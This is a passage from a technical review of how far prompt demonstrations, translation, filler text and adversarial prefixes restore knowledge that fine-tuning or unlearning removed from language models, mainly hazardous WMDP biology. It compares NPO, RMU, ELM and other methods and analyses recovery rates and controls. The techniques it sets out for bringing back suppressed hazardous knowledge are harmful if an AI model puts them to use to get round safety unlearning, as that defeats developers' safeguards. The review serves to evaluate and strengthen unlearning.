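A vector that shifts as the score falls might cause the drop or only accompany it. To test this, the researchers took the original model's task vector for a test and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test that asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, this raised scores by 7.3 points on average in one set of runs. In one case, subtracting the vector for the newly trained task raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which task an input activates, and that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

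The subtraction result is more persuasive because it adds nothing from the original model, so whatever raised the score must still have been in the fine-tuned weights. Some of the gain from addition could come from a reminder of the answer format, since Todd and colleagues found that task vectors often carry information about which words are possible answers. Jiang and colleagues also report the best addition result from five layers, which favours the intervention. Gains of this size are also consistent with some real loss of knowledge.

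One of their findings poses a problem for in-context relearning. The next table gives average scores on the four tests, with zero and five demonstrations, before and after fine-tuning on a series of classification tasks.

| Model | No demonstrations: before | After | Five demonstrations: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 42.2 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8b-chat | 50.7 | 45.5 | 56.3 | 47.7 |
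| Mistral-7b-instruct | 40.9 | 40.1 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 41.2 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 48.0 |

After fine-tuning, performance fell further with demonstrations than without them in all four models. In Llama2-7b-chat, demonstrations had raised performance by about four points before fine-tuning and lowered it by almost 11 afterwards. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a distortion in how the model infers a task from examples. So a model can retain a capability but lose the ability to infer from a prompt that it should use it. If demonstrations fail to restore a capability in such a model, that is weak evidence that the capability is gone. Adding an activation by hand may still restore it.

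*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning without forgetting, instead interprets a large change in the task vector as a possible sign that training has damaged or erased the circuit for the task. It reports that its method kept the vector very close to the original (a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) and preserved five of the ten most important attention heads. The two interpretations are compatible, because a vector can change either when the circuit breaks or when the input activates something else. The change alone doesn't show which happened, so interventions like those of Jiang and colleagues are needed.

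The most detailed and most recent evidence comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), in which Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a model from scratch on biographies of two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it only on new people. The new people's hometowns, employers and other details came from the same pool of answers as the second group's, while the first group had a separate pool. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed early, partly recovered even though none of those facts appeared in the fine-tuning data, and then declined slowly. The recovery must have drawn on knowledge that survived the collapse.

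They explain this with a small mathematical model of memory. Queries about different people are worded similarly, so their internal representations share a component, whose strength is α. Each step of training on new facts pushes the activations for every old fact in the same direction, towards the new answers, at a speed proportional to α. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the output layer now favours the new answers over the old ones. Modern language models also rescale their activations to a fixed size at several points (normalization), so a large shared push shrinks the part that identifies each person. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the push interferes with them too, and training reverses it. Training does not reverse the small changes specific to each old fact, which keep building up.

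Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by taking the trained model's scores for possible next tokens and subtracting the average change across the old facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts about invented people or real products. Removing the largest component of fine-tuning's change to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Recall of the old facts also recovered by itself as training continued on the invented people, but it never did on the real products. This is probably because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared push stays useful and training doesn't undo it.

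On this evidence, forgetting involves both lost access and real erosion, in proportions that change during training. Palit and colleagues restored the facts by editing weights and scores. They didn't test whether demonstrations would do the same, but it is plausible that they could reverse some of the damage. One added vector could cancel a push that is the same for every fact, much as Jiang and colleagues subtracted the new task's vector, but it couldn't correct thousands of separate errors in individual facts. So if demonstrations work mainly by forming a task vector, they should be good at reversing lost access and nearly useless against erosion. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and they expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

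*A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to changes in the output embeddings of tokens that the new data lack. A token's output embedding is the list of numbers from which the model computes that token's score as a possible next token. The paper's tests used Korean text as the main new material and froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the affected output embeddings reduced forgetting, while freezing the matching input embeddings changed it by no more than 1.5 per cent. In Palit and colleagues' small memory model, by contrast, the output weights for the old answers barely changed, and undoing the shared push restored recall almost entirely without reversing the fine-tuning of the output weights. The results may differ because teaching a model Korean causes different damage from teaching it facts about new people. In both accounts, much of the old knowledge survives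 in the earlier layers. Demonstrations can change the activations that reach the output layer but not the output embeddings, so they seem more likely to undo the kind of damage that Palit and colleagues found.

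## How much removed knowledge do examples in the prompt bring back?

In experiments on in-context relearning, recovery ranges from none to almost complete. In one experiment, five solved biology questions in the prompt brought an unlearned model to within 0.006 of the original model's score. In another, which used the same unlearning method and a very similar model, the score stayed at the level of guessing with solved questions in the prompt. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers unlearned the models and scored the answers.

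Demonstrations often help an intact model too, so an unlearned model's gain doesn't by itself show how much removed knowledge came back. A fairer measure is how much the gap between the two models shrinks when both get the same prompt. Suppose the original model scores 60 without demonstrations and 70 with them, while the unlearned model scores 30 and then 50. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, so the demonstrations close a third of it, although the unlearned model gains 20 points. The shares of the gap given below were calculated this way and don't come from the papers.

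### Harry Potter summaries as a prompt

An early test used the model from *Who's Harry Potter*, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had unlearned the novels. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined whether general text about the books in the prompt would bring back details that the text didn't contain. It used Familiarity, a score from *Who's Harry Potter*. The model continues short passages about Harry Potter for 20 tokens, and GPT-4 grades each continuation. A continuation gets 1 if it contains names or details that are unique to the books and absent from the passage, 0.2 if it has only typical themes, such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. Familiarity is the average of these grades.

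Without added text, the unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77 per cent below the original model and implies an original score of about 0.39. Lynch and colleagues then put one of three texts in the prompt: the first few lines of the first book, a one-paragraph summary of the series or a three-paragraph summary. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, and the researchers tried to keep the answers to the test passages out of them. The added text raised the unlearned model's score and narrowed the gap with the original model, but did not close it. Lynch and colleagues show the size of these gains only in a bar chart.

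Some of the gain may be copying. Even the short summary names Hogwarts, Voldemort, Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley. GPT-4, the grader, was told to look for references that don't appear in the prompt. But if it saw only the test passage and not the summary placed before it, a model that repeated "Hogwarts" from the summary would get full marks. Testing a model never trained on Harry Potter would have measured this effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

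The Familiarity score also rises when the model uses words that this unlearning method trained it to avoid. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, even without added text in the prompt. So the score of 0.09 greatly overstated what the model had lost, and the summaries may have restored its tendency to use the books' vocabulary more than its knowledge of the plot.

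### Solved questions as a prompt

Later tests put solved questions in the prompt and score answers that are definitely right or wrong. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared their unlearning method with five older ones. They kept 189 biology questions with short answers from a version of WMDP without duplicates or skill-based questions, and split them in half. The demonstrations came from one half and the 95 test questions from the other, so no demonstration stated the fact under test. Each run put the same five or ten randomly chosen demonstrations before every test question. The score was the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of the correct answer.

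Sondej and colleagues describe the demonstrations as separate from the unlearning data, but according to their account of the dataset, the models unlearned paraphrases of all 189 facts, including those in the demonstrations. To keep side effects equal across methods, they stopped training once a model's predictions on ordinary encyclopedia text had drifted past a small fixed limit. Within that limit, they tried five settings for each method and kept the one with the lowest score after five demonstrations. The published scores therefore show each older method at the most resistant of its five settings, and a longer search might have found more resistant ones.

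Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended WMDP to include tests with demonstrations. They drew the demonstrations from three sources at different distances from the hazardous material: other WMDP questions, 100 safe "boundary questions" that GPT-5.2 wrote on neighbouring topics, and high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. Each demonstration gave a question and the text of its correct answer. For the test question, the researchers took whichever letter from A to D the model scored highest as its choice.

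Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran the smallest of these tests in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They used gradient ascent on Yi-6B for each of 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and program code, then put five demonstrations from the forget set into the prompt.

The table gives the results for removed knowledge. Scores from Sondej and colleagues and from Lynch and colleagues run from 0 to 1, and the others are percentages of correct answers. UNDIAL takes a model's own earlier predictions, lowers the scores of the words to forget, and trains the model to match the result. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with a small sample of retain data.

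| Study and model | Unlearning method | In the prompt | Unlearned model, without → with | Original model, without → with | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | *Who's Harry Potter* | Opening lines or a summary | 0.09 → higher | about 0.39 without | some |
| Sondej and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 5 WMDP questions | 0.139 → 0.511 | 0.495 → 0.517 | 98% |
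| Same | UNDIAL | Same | 0.132 → 0.510 | Same | 98% |
| Same | Gradient difference | Same | 0.320 → 0.394 | Same | 30% |
| Same | RMU | Same | 0.205 → 0.294 | Same | 23% |
| Same | SimNPO | Same | 0.084 → 0.148 | Same | 10% |
| Sondej and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | NPO | 5 WMDP questions | 0.062 → 0.111 | 0.102 → 0.163 | none |
| Same | UNDIAL | Same | 0.055 → 0.101 | Same | none |
| Diamant and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | ELM | School and college biology | 26.6 → 55.8 | 65.9 → 63.6 | 80% |
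| Same | ELM | Safe boundary questions | 26.6 → 47.1 | 65.9 → 64.2 | 56% |
| Same | ELM | Other WMDP questions | 26.6 → 39.7 | 65.9 → 65.0 | 36% |
| Same | RMU, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad | Any of the three | 25.3–45.6 → 24.4–28.8 | 65.9 → 63.6–65.0 | none |
| Diamant and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | ELM | School and college biology | 33.2 → 39.1 | 69.1 → 67.6 | 21% |
| Same | ELM | Safe boundary questions | 33.2 → 34.3 | 69.1 → 70.2 | none |
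| Same | ELM | Other WMDP questions | 33.2 → 29.6 | 69.1 → 70.9 | none |
| Same | RMU, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad | Any of the three | 25.0–29.5 → 24.7–26.5 | 69.1 → 67.6–70.9 | none |
| Xu and colleagues, Yi-6B | Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 5 items from the forget set | 0.00 → 0.01 | 78.9 without | none |

### Nearly complete recovery after NPO and UNDIAL

On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO had cut the score by almost three quarters, and five demonstrations reversed nearly all of that drop. With ten demonstrations, the NPO model scored 0.544 and the UNDIAL model 0.539, against 0.549 for the original. The demonstrations covered other facts, so they could not have contained the answers. A change in answer format can't explain the recovery either, since even picking at random from four visible options would give the correct one a probability of only about 0.25.

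This experiment also lacked a control model that had never been trained on the subject, but the other models partly substitute for one. Given the same five demonstrations, the SimNPO model reached only 0.148, and the model unlearned with RepSelect, the researchers' own method, stayed at 0.001. The demonstrations were thus not enough on their own to give every model a high score. The comparison is imperfect because training had pushed both models away from these answers, and a model never trained on the subject might do better.

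The recovery after NPO looks like what the task-selection account predicts when training lowers a task's prior weight but leaves the knowledge intact. The other three methods fit this pattern less well. Between five and ten demonstrations, the original model gained 0.032, while the gradient difference model gained 0.021, the RMU model 0.024 and the SimNPO model 0.009. These three models remained well below the original and had stopped catching up, which suggests damaged knowledge under the same account. But each curve has only three points, from one random draw of demonstrations and 95 questions. That is too little data to settle this, especially since Xie and colleagues found that even the order of the examples affects accuracy.

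Scores with demonstrations are easy to misread without the scores from before them. Five demonstrations raised the scores of the gradient difference and SimNPO models by similar amounts, 0.074 and 0.064. Sondej and colleagues' main results list only the scores with demonstrations, 0.394 for gradient difference and 0.148 for SimNPO, so gradient difference appears to have failed far worse. But the gradient difference model already scored 0.320 without demonstrations, about two thirds of the original model's score, so unlearning had never removed most of what it could answer.

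The problem is worse on Qwen3.5-9B. Without demonstrations, the original model scored 0.102, while the supposedly unlearned models scored higher, at 0.123 (RMU), 0.170 (gradient difference) and 0.215 (SimNPO), so they had no lost performance to recover. This is probably because the researchers chose the settings using only the scores with five demonstrations, where all three models do score below the original.

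NPO and UNDIAL did lower the score on Qwen. Five demonstrations raised it, but they raised the original model's score by more, so the gap between the unlearned models and the original grew slightly. With ten demonstrations, NPO scored 0.246 and UNDIAL 0.223, against 0.222 for the original. Going from no recovery at five examples to full recovery at ten would match the sudden jumps in the simplified arithmetic of task selection, but it could also be noise. The gradient difference model scored 0.170 without demonstrations, 0.094 with five and 0.228 with ten, and no account of recovery predicts that path. The original model's score more than doubled with ten demonstrations, which suggests that the score on Qwen depended heavily on whether the model had picked up the expected answer format.

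### Demonstrations that make an unlearned model worse

In Diamant and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations mostly failed to help models unlearned with RMU, NPO, SimNPO or OrthoGrad, and often made them perform worse. The clearest case is SimNPO on Zephyr-7B. Without demonstrations, this model answered 45.6 per cent of the hazardous biology questions correctly, so a good deal of the knowledge was still accessible after unlearning. With demonstrations from any of the three sources, its accuracy fell to just under 27 per cent.

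Demonstrations don't change the weights, so the model still had whatever knowledge produced the 45.6 per cent score, and the prompt made it unavailable. It also scored 67 per cent on the safe boundary questions without demonstrations and exactly 25 per cent with them. A score near chance after demonstrations is therefore not evidence that this model has lost a capability.

The exact scores suggest that the models went wrong by giving the same letter to nearly every question. Four methods, two models and three sources of demonstrations give 24 scores on the hazardous questions, and half of them are either 24.67 or 24.74 per cent, a difference of one question in about 1,270. Models that guessed independently would differ by a percentage point or more, whereas models that kept giving the same letter would all score close to the share of questions for which that letter is correct. The same pattern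 appears on the boundary questions, where all eight models scored exactly 25 out of 100 when the demonstrations were also boundary questions.

If this reading is right, the demonstrations left the models unable to choose between options on biology questions, so the test could not have detected any recovered knowledge. Jiang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in chat models after ordinary fine-tuning, and unlearning may disrupt the same mechanism for inferring a task from examples.

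There is direct evidence that some of these models kept the knowledge. An adversarial prefix optimised with access to the weights raised the SimNPO version of Llama-3-8B from 26.1 to 60.1 per cent, while the RMU version reached only 28.1. Models that fail in the same way with ordinary demonstrations can therefore differ greatly in how much they still know. The RMU version may really have lost the knowledge, but it had also lost 20 points on MMLU and answered only 26 of the 100 safe boundary questions, all of which the original model got right. RMU therefore damaged a lot of this model's knowledge of ordinary biology along with the hazardous kind.

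### School biology brings back hazardous biology

The exception was ELM on Zephyr-7B, whose accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 26.6 to 55.8 per cent when the prompt contained examples from school and college biology. This closed four fifths of the gap to the original model. Diamant and colleagues report that ELM's accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, then fell slightly at the largest numbers, while the other methods' accuracy stayed flat. They report no comparable recovery in cybersecurity.

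The more closely the demonstrations resembled the forbidden material, the less they restored. Of the three sources, school biology helped most and other WMDP questions least, the opposite of what one might expect if demonstrations worked by supplying useful facts. The order was the same on Llama-3-8B, where school biology raised the ELM model's accuracy by six points and other WMDP questions lowered it by almost four.

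A plausible reason is that demonstrations can have two opposing effects. They indicate that the user wants correct answers to biology questions, which should help. But demonstrations from WMDP also resemble the text on which the model learned to fail or, with ELM, to write like a novice. Correct answers about school biology would convey the same request without triggering that failure. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Prompts with correct answers from history or geography would help test it, because they would show that the user wants correct answers with even less risk of triggering the failure, but would be unrelated to biology.

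Demonstrations also brought back harmless knowledge that ELM was not meant to remove. Without demonstrations, the ELM version of Zephyr scored 46.3 per cent on school and college biology, compared with 72.0 for the original model, and 28 per cent on the safe boundary questions, compared with 98. Its boundary score rose to 77 per cent with WMDP demonstrations and 93 per cent with boundary demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have removed a general obstruction to answering multiple-choice biology questions, which brought back the hazardous answers along with the rest.

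Some of the improvement could come from better handling of four labelled options, but not all of it, because 55.8 per cent is far above guessing. The boundary scores need more caution. GPT-5.2 wrote those questions to be of doctoral difficulty, yet the original Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, answered all 100 correctly. The correct options may be longer or more precise than the others, or differ in some other noticeable way, and a model could then recover its score by using such clues. On Llama-3-8B, ELM's score on these questions fell from 48 per cent without demonstrations to 46 with boundary questions in the prompt and 33 with WMDP questions.

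### A model too damaged to use its prompt

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, examples in the prompt brought back almost nothing. The original Yi-6B had an accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the forget set. After 100 unlearning requests, it scored 0.00, and five demonstrations from the forget set raised this to 0.01. Fine-tuning the model again on the forget set brought accuracy back to 78.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that only changes to the weights, not to the prompt, can restore what a model in this state has lost.

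That is probably true for this model, but the whole model had collapsed. Xu and colleagues class this as catastrophic forgetting, in which performance also breaks down on material the model was meant to retain. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 39.6 per cent to zero. A model in that condition can't do much with any prompt, because gradient ascent has destroyed its ability to learn in context along with everything else.

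The researchers also measured how far the unlearned model's average activations had moved from the original's, across all layers and along two main directions. The distance was 31.7. Demonstrations reduced it only to 30.8, while fine-tuning on the forget set reduced it to 1.0. If demonstrations work by forming a task vector, they require layers that still respond to examples in roughly the original way, and the unlearned model's layers evidently didn't.

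Neither the score of zero nor the failure to raise it is strong evidence that the knowledge was removed. A model never trained on this text would still predict some of it correctly, so a score of zero means the model lost far more than its memory of the text. The recovery through fine-tuning is hard to interpret for the same reason. Even fine-tuning on the same amount of unrelated text brought the score back to 65.7 per cent, but part of that recovery must be the return of ordinary language ability.

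A milder version of the same unlearning would make a more informative experiment. After a single removal request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set only to between 58 and 65 per cent, depending on the learning rate. The model kept most of its other abilities, so it could still have used demonstrations. The published test with five demonstrations covers only the collapsed model.

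### Descriptions of a face

Models that process images as well as text can also receive images as context. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 13 unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can name celebrities from photographs. The methods included NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, as well as methods that change only the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into activations for the language part. The researchers used 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities and made the model forget three of the celebrities. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the person's name or an equivalent.

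For the in-context test, Lin and colleagues placed text before the question that related to the forgotten person without naming them, such as a description of their attributes or of things associated with them. This text is closer to the Harry Potter summaries than to the solved biology questions because it doesn't include demonstrations. They conclude that many current methods hide the target knowledge more than they remove it. They base this on the in-context test together with two kinds of further fine-tuning, so it isn't a finding about context alone.

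The model could also get the name right in this test from the text alone. If the text says that a person played a certain role in a certain film, a language model can name the actor without the photograph. This matters most for methods that change only the vision encoder. They leave the language part unchanged, so the link from a description to a name should survive even if the link from the face to the name is completely gone. One could check this by giving the model the same description with a photograph of someone else, or with no photograph. If the forgotten name still appeared, the description would be enough to explain it.

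### Why NPO looks fragile in one study and sturdy in another

The results disagree most about NPO. Sondej and colleagues found that five WMDP questions closed 98 per cent of the gap on Llama-3.1-8B. Diamant and colleagues found that WMDP questions lowered the NPO model's accuracy from 29.5 to 24.7 per cent on Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size and family.

The two NPO models had lost very different amounts. Sondej and colleagues stopped training at a tight limit on side effects. Diamant and colleagues set no such limit and looked for the settings that gave the sharpest drop on WMDP for the least damage to MMLU. Their NPO model lost 11 points on MMLU and could answer only 36 of the 100 safe boundary questions. Light unlearning leaves more knowledge to recover and preserves the model's ability to use demonstrations. Heavy unlearning can damage both, so a failure to recover the knowledge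 could have either cause. Differences in unlearning strength are the biggest obstacle to comparing the studies, since it's hard to tell from a method's name how strongly the researchers applied it.

Even within one study, the same unlearning method can produce different models depending on its settings. For a separate test, Sondej and colleagues kept the limit on side effects but chose settings for resistance to fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five older methods then scored between 0.136 and 0.160 on the biology questions before any attack, while the original model scored 0.160. Those models had hardly unlearned anything. If the researchers had added demonstrations to the prompt, high scores would have shown only that the knowledge had never been removed.

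The text used for unlearning may also matter. Sondej and colleagues trained their models on short sentences that state little beyond the tested facts. NPO can reach its objective on such sentences by making those particular strings unlikely, with little effect on what the model knows about the surrounding subject. A few solved questions in the prompt might then be enough to make the model use knowledge that the training left unchanged.

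The two studies also score answers differently. Suppose demonstrations raise the probability of the right option from 5 to 30 per cent, while the leading wrong option falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The answer probability has risen sixfold, but the model still picks the wrong letter, so its multiple-choice accuracy is unchanged. Accuracy therefore doesn't show partial recovery, and it shows no recovery at all in a model that always picks the same letter. Answer probability can rise without any knowledge being recovered, because the model has learned what kind of answer to give, as happened with the original Qwen. It therefore has to be compared with the original model's score under the same prompt.

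One experiment could separate these two explanations. It would give the same demonstrations to the NPO version of Llama-3-8B that Diamant and colleagues tested, but measure the probability of the written answer instead of the letter. If that probability rose to near the original model's level, the letter format would have hidden the recovery. If it stayed low, heavier unlearning would be the better explanation.

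The similarity between the demonstrations and the test questions has no consistent effect across the studies. For ELM, distant examples worked better than close ones. For NPO and UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B, examples from the same benchmark worked almost perfectly, even though the models had unlearned paraphrases of those examples. The RMU results are the hardest to explain. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text, so a prompt full of WMDP questions should lower accuracy, and on Zephyr-7B it did, from 31.7 to 24.9 per cent. But in Sondej and colleagues' tests, the same kind of prompt raised the RMU model's score from 0.205 to 0.294. The limit on side effects may have weakened the scrambling there.

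Recovery varies between models even with the same unlearning method and prompt. School biology examples closed 80 per cent of the gap for ELM on Zephyr-7B but 21 per cent on Llama-3-8B. Diamant and colleagues used weights published by ELM's creators in both cases. All the models in these tests have fewer than ten billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found that size helps task learning far more than task recognition, so it's uncertain whether recovery would be more common in a much larger model. It would also be harder to distinguish from new learning.

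## Is it recovery, new learning or only a change in how the model answers?

Examples in the prompt can bring an unlearned model's score closer to the original model's even if the model recovers none of the lost facts. Researchers need separate controls to test whether it has stopped refusing to answer, worked out the answers from information in the prompt, or become better at picking the most likely of four options.

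### Models that stop refusing to answer

Solved questions from an unrelated subject can't teach a model the knowledge it lost. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) used such questions to test two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. One task was to unlearn biology as a whole, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set and MMLU's biology and medicine questions as the test. The other tasks used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The researchers put five solved multiple-choice questions before each test question, all from one of 17 other subjects, such as high-school physics, marketing or jurisprudence. They also rephrased and translated the test questions. For each model, they report the prompt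 that gave the highest accuracy.

Their scoring counts a question as wrong if the model doesn't choose an option. This means that

accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on the answered questions.

The paper gives accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered questions, and dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions answered. After LLMU, Llama's accuracy on general biology was 0.117 overall and 0.572 on answered questions, so it answered only about 20 per cent of the questions. Five examples from college chemistry raised these accuracies to 0.396 and 0.643, so it then answered about 62 per cent. If its accuracy on answered questions had stayed at 0.572, answering more questions would still have raised its overall accuracy to 0.352. Answering more often therefore explains about 84 per cent of the gain in overall accuracy.

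A gain of this kind can still expose retained knowledge. Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of questions answered rose by 41 points. If the model's results on the questions it already answered did not change, it got 68 per cent of the newly answered ones right, close to the original model's accuracy of 69.6 per cent. The unlearned model had evidently been declining questions that it could answer.

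The next table gives the same calculation for every case where five examples were the most effective prompt. The last column shows the rise in accuracy divided by the rise in the share of questions answered.

| Model and method | Test | Subject of the examples | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Newly answered questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | General biology | College chemistry | 0.117 → 0.396 | 20% → 62% | 0.572 → 0.643 | 68% |
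| Zephyr, LLMU | General biology | High-school physics | 0.074 → 0.259 | 16% → 48% | 0.472 → 0.535 | 57% |
| Llama, RMU | General biology | Jurisprudence | 0.136 → 0.376 | 40% → 89% | 0.342 → 0.424 | 49% |
| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 0.106 → 0.241 | 27% → 65% | 0.398 → 0.373 | 36% |
| Llama, RMU | WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 0.108 → 0.213 | 36% → 70% | 0.296 → 0.304 | 31% |

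In the bottom row, accuracy almost doubled, but the model got only 31 per cent of the newly answered questions right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. Nearly all of the gain comes from the model picking an option where it used to write something else. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this case from the LLMU cases at the top of the table, where the model did have the knowledge to answer many of the questions.

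Accuracy on answered questions also has a weakness, because a model may answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. Llama scored 0.572 on the fifth of the biology questions it answered, which is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. The problem is smaller in the last column of the table, but even with examples the model left 38 per cent of the questions unanswered. If it guessed on all of those, its overall accuracy would be about 0.49, well below the original model's.

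The way Doshi and Stickland chose their models also made refusals likely. They tuned each model until its accuracy on the unlearning test fell below 20 per cent while its general abilities stayed acceptable. A model that had lost all its biology and guessed on every question would score about 25 per cent and fail this requirement. The requirement therefore favours models that don't pick an option at all. (The exception is the RMU version of Zephyr for WMDP, which Li and colleagues had already published.)

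The paper's largest percentage gains did not come from giving the model examples. Translating the questions into Farsi raised the cybersecurity score of the LLMU version of Llama by more than 1,700 per cent, but only from 0.010 to 0.178, which is still below chance. At least one kind of prompt helped in eleven cases. Giving five examples worked best in five of those cases, translation in another five and simpler vocabulary in one.

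### Forcing the model to choose

Diamant and colleagues avoided the problem of refusals by taking whichever letter the model scored highest as its answer. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared this forced choice with the written answer for eight unlearning methods and three model families.

After RMU, Zephyr wrote a valid answer letter for 36.9 per cent of the WMDP biology questions and got 38.7 per cent of those right. When forced to choose an answer to the remaining questions, it was right 25.2 per cent of the time, about the same as blind guessing. Doshi and Stickland tested the same published model, with similar results. Translating the questions into Hindi raised the share it answered from 37 to 91 per cent, but it got only about 27 per cent of the newly answered questions right.

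Written and forced-choice accuracy were strongly correlated across the methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that answer format generally doesn't hide knowledge in unlearned models, and that formatting better explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. The two papers agree about RMU on Zephyr. Refusals did hide knowledge under LLMU, but Jang and colleagues didn't test that method, so the papers don't conflict. Experimenters therefore have to check the answer rate separately for each method.

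Low accuracy under a forced choice shows that the prompt failed to bring the knowledge out, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. A forced choice can reveal only knowledge that reaches the model's last layer, and RMU scrambles activations in a middle layer, which could make the scores for the four letters meaningless. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the same RMU version of Zephyr on ordinary web text, and its accuracy on WMDP biology returned to 0.657, compared with 0.663 for the original. A thousand steps of general web text are unlikely to have taught it that much virology. The RMU version of Llama, which had scored close to chance on its newly answered questions, recovered to 0.720, slightly above the original.

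### Irrelevant text as a control

After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr had a forced-choice accuracy of about 30 per cent on WMDP biology. When Jang and colleagues put meaningless Hindi placeholder text before each question, with no examples, accuracy rose to 57 per cent. Similar text in English or Latin raised it to about 40 per cent. Filler text can't teach biology or demonstrate an answer format, so the additional correct answers must come from knowledge in the weights. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the learned suppression, but they haven't tested this.

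The written scores for ELM are less reliable than the forced-choice ones. According to the published table, the model answered 94 per cent of the unmodified questions and got 30.5 per cent of those right. That implies an overall accuracy of 28.6 per cent, but the table lists 18.3. Five entries in that row also match those in the row for questions translated into Vietnamese, probably because of a copying error. A separate table confirms the forced-choice score of about 30 per cent.

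Diamant and colleagues raised the accuracy of the Zephyr ELM model to 55.8 per cent with school and college biology examples, but the Hindi filler raised it about as high. Much of that gain may therefore not depend on the content of the examples, or even on their being examples. In the Llama-3-8B ELM model, school biology examples raised accuracy by only six points, whereas the Hindi filler raised it from 34.5 to 59.2 per cent, so the small gain from examples greatly understated how much knowledge the model retained.

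Some text has the opposite effect and makes an unlearned model fail on questions it can normally answer. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget set, and left the correct option unchanged. The original Zephyr generally did a little better after the change, since one wrong option was easier to rule out. The RMU version lost nearly 30 points on college biology and 28 points on MMLU overall.

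One term from the forget set was enough to trigger the failure. This makes it more plausible that demonstrations about the forgotten subject can suppress the knowledge they are meant to reveal.

### Teaching a model a concept it doesn't have

All these controls deal with prompts that contain no useful information. Other prompts supply the lost knowledge, or enough information for the model to work it out. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that such prompts can defeat even perfect unlearning.

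They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, the concepts built from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. If a user writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

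"UnUnlearning" argues that a suitable prompt can make an unlearned model, M̂, respond to the material it should have lost, X̂, approximately as the original model, M, would: M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂). The paper calls this "ununlearning" and defines it to include knowledge that the model never had. For example, no unlearning method can remove knowledge of tigers more thoroughly than never training on them, and a user could still teach a model that was never trained on them about tigers through the prompt.

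Shumailov and colleagues focus on preventing a capability altogether and leave aside unlearning for privacy. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, but it shows why a model's success after unlearning isn't evidence of suppressed knowledge if a model never trained on that knowledge could do as well. Even without an explicit definition, a capable model could infer what a tiger is from a few animals labelled "tiger" or "not a tiger".

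The argument is much weaker for arbitrary facts, such as an invented novelist's birthplace, because a model can't work them out unless the prompt states them or gives a clue. Hazardous biology is in between, because a good student could work out some WMDP answers from general biology, while others depend on the result of a particular experiment. The better a model is at reasoning, the more answers it can work out, so a control model that was never trained on the material should be about as capable as the model it is compared with.

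### What a model that never saw the data can do

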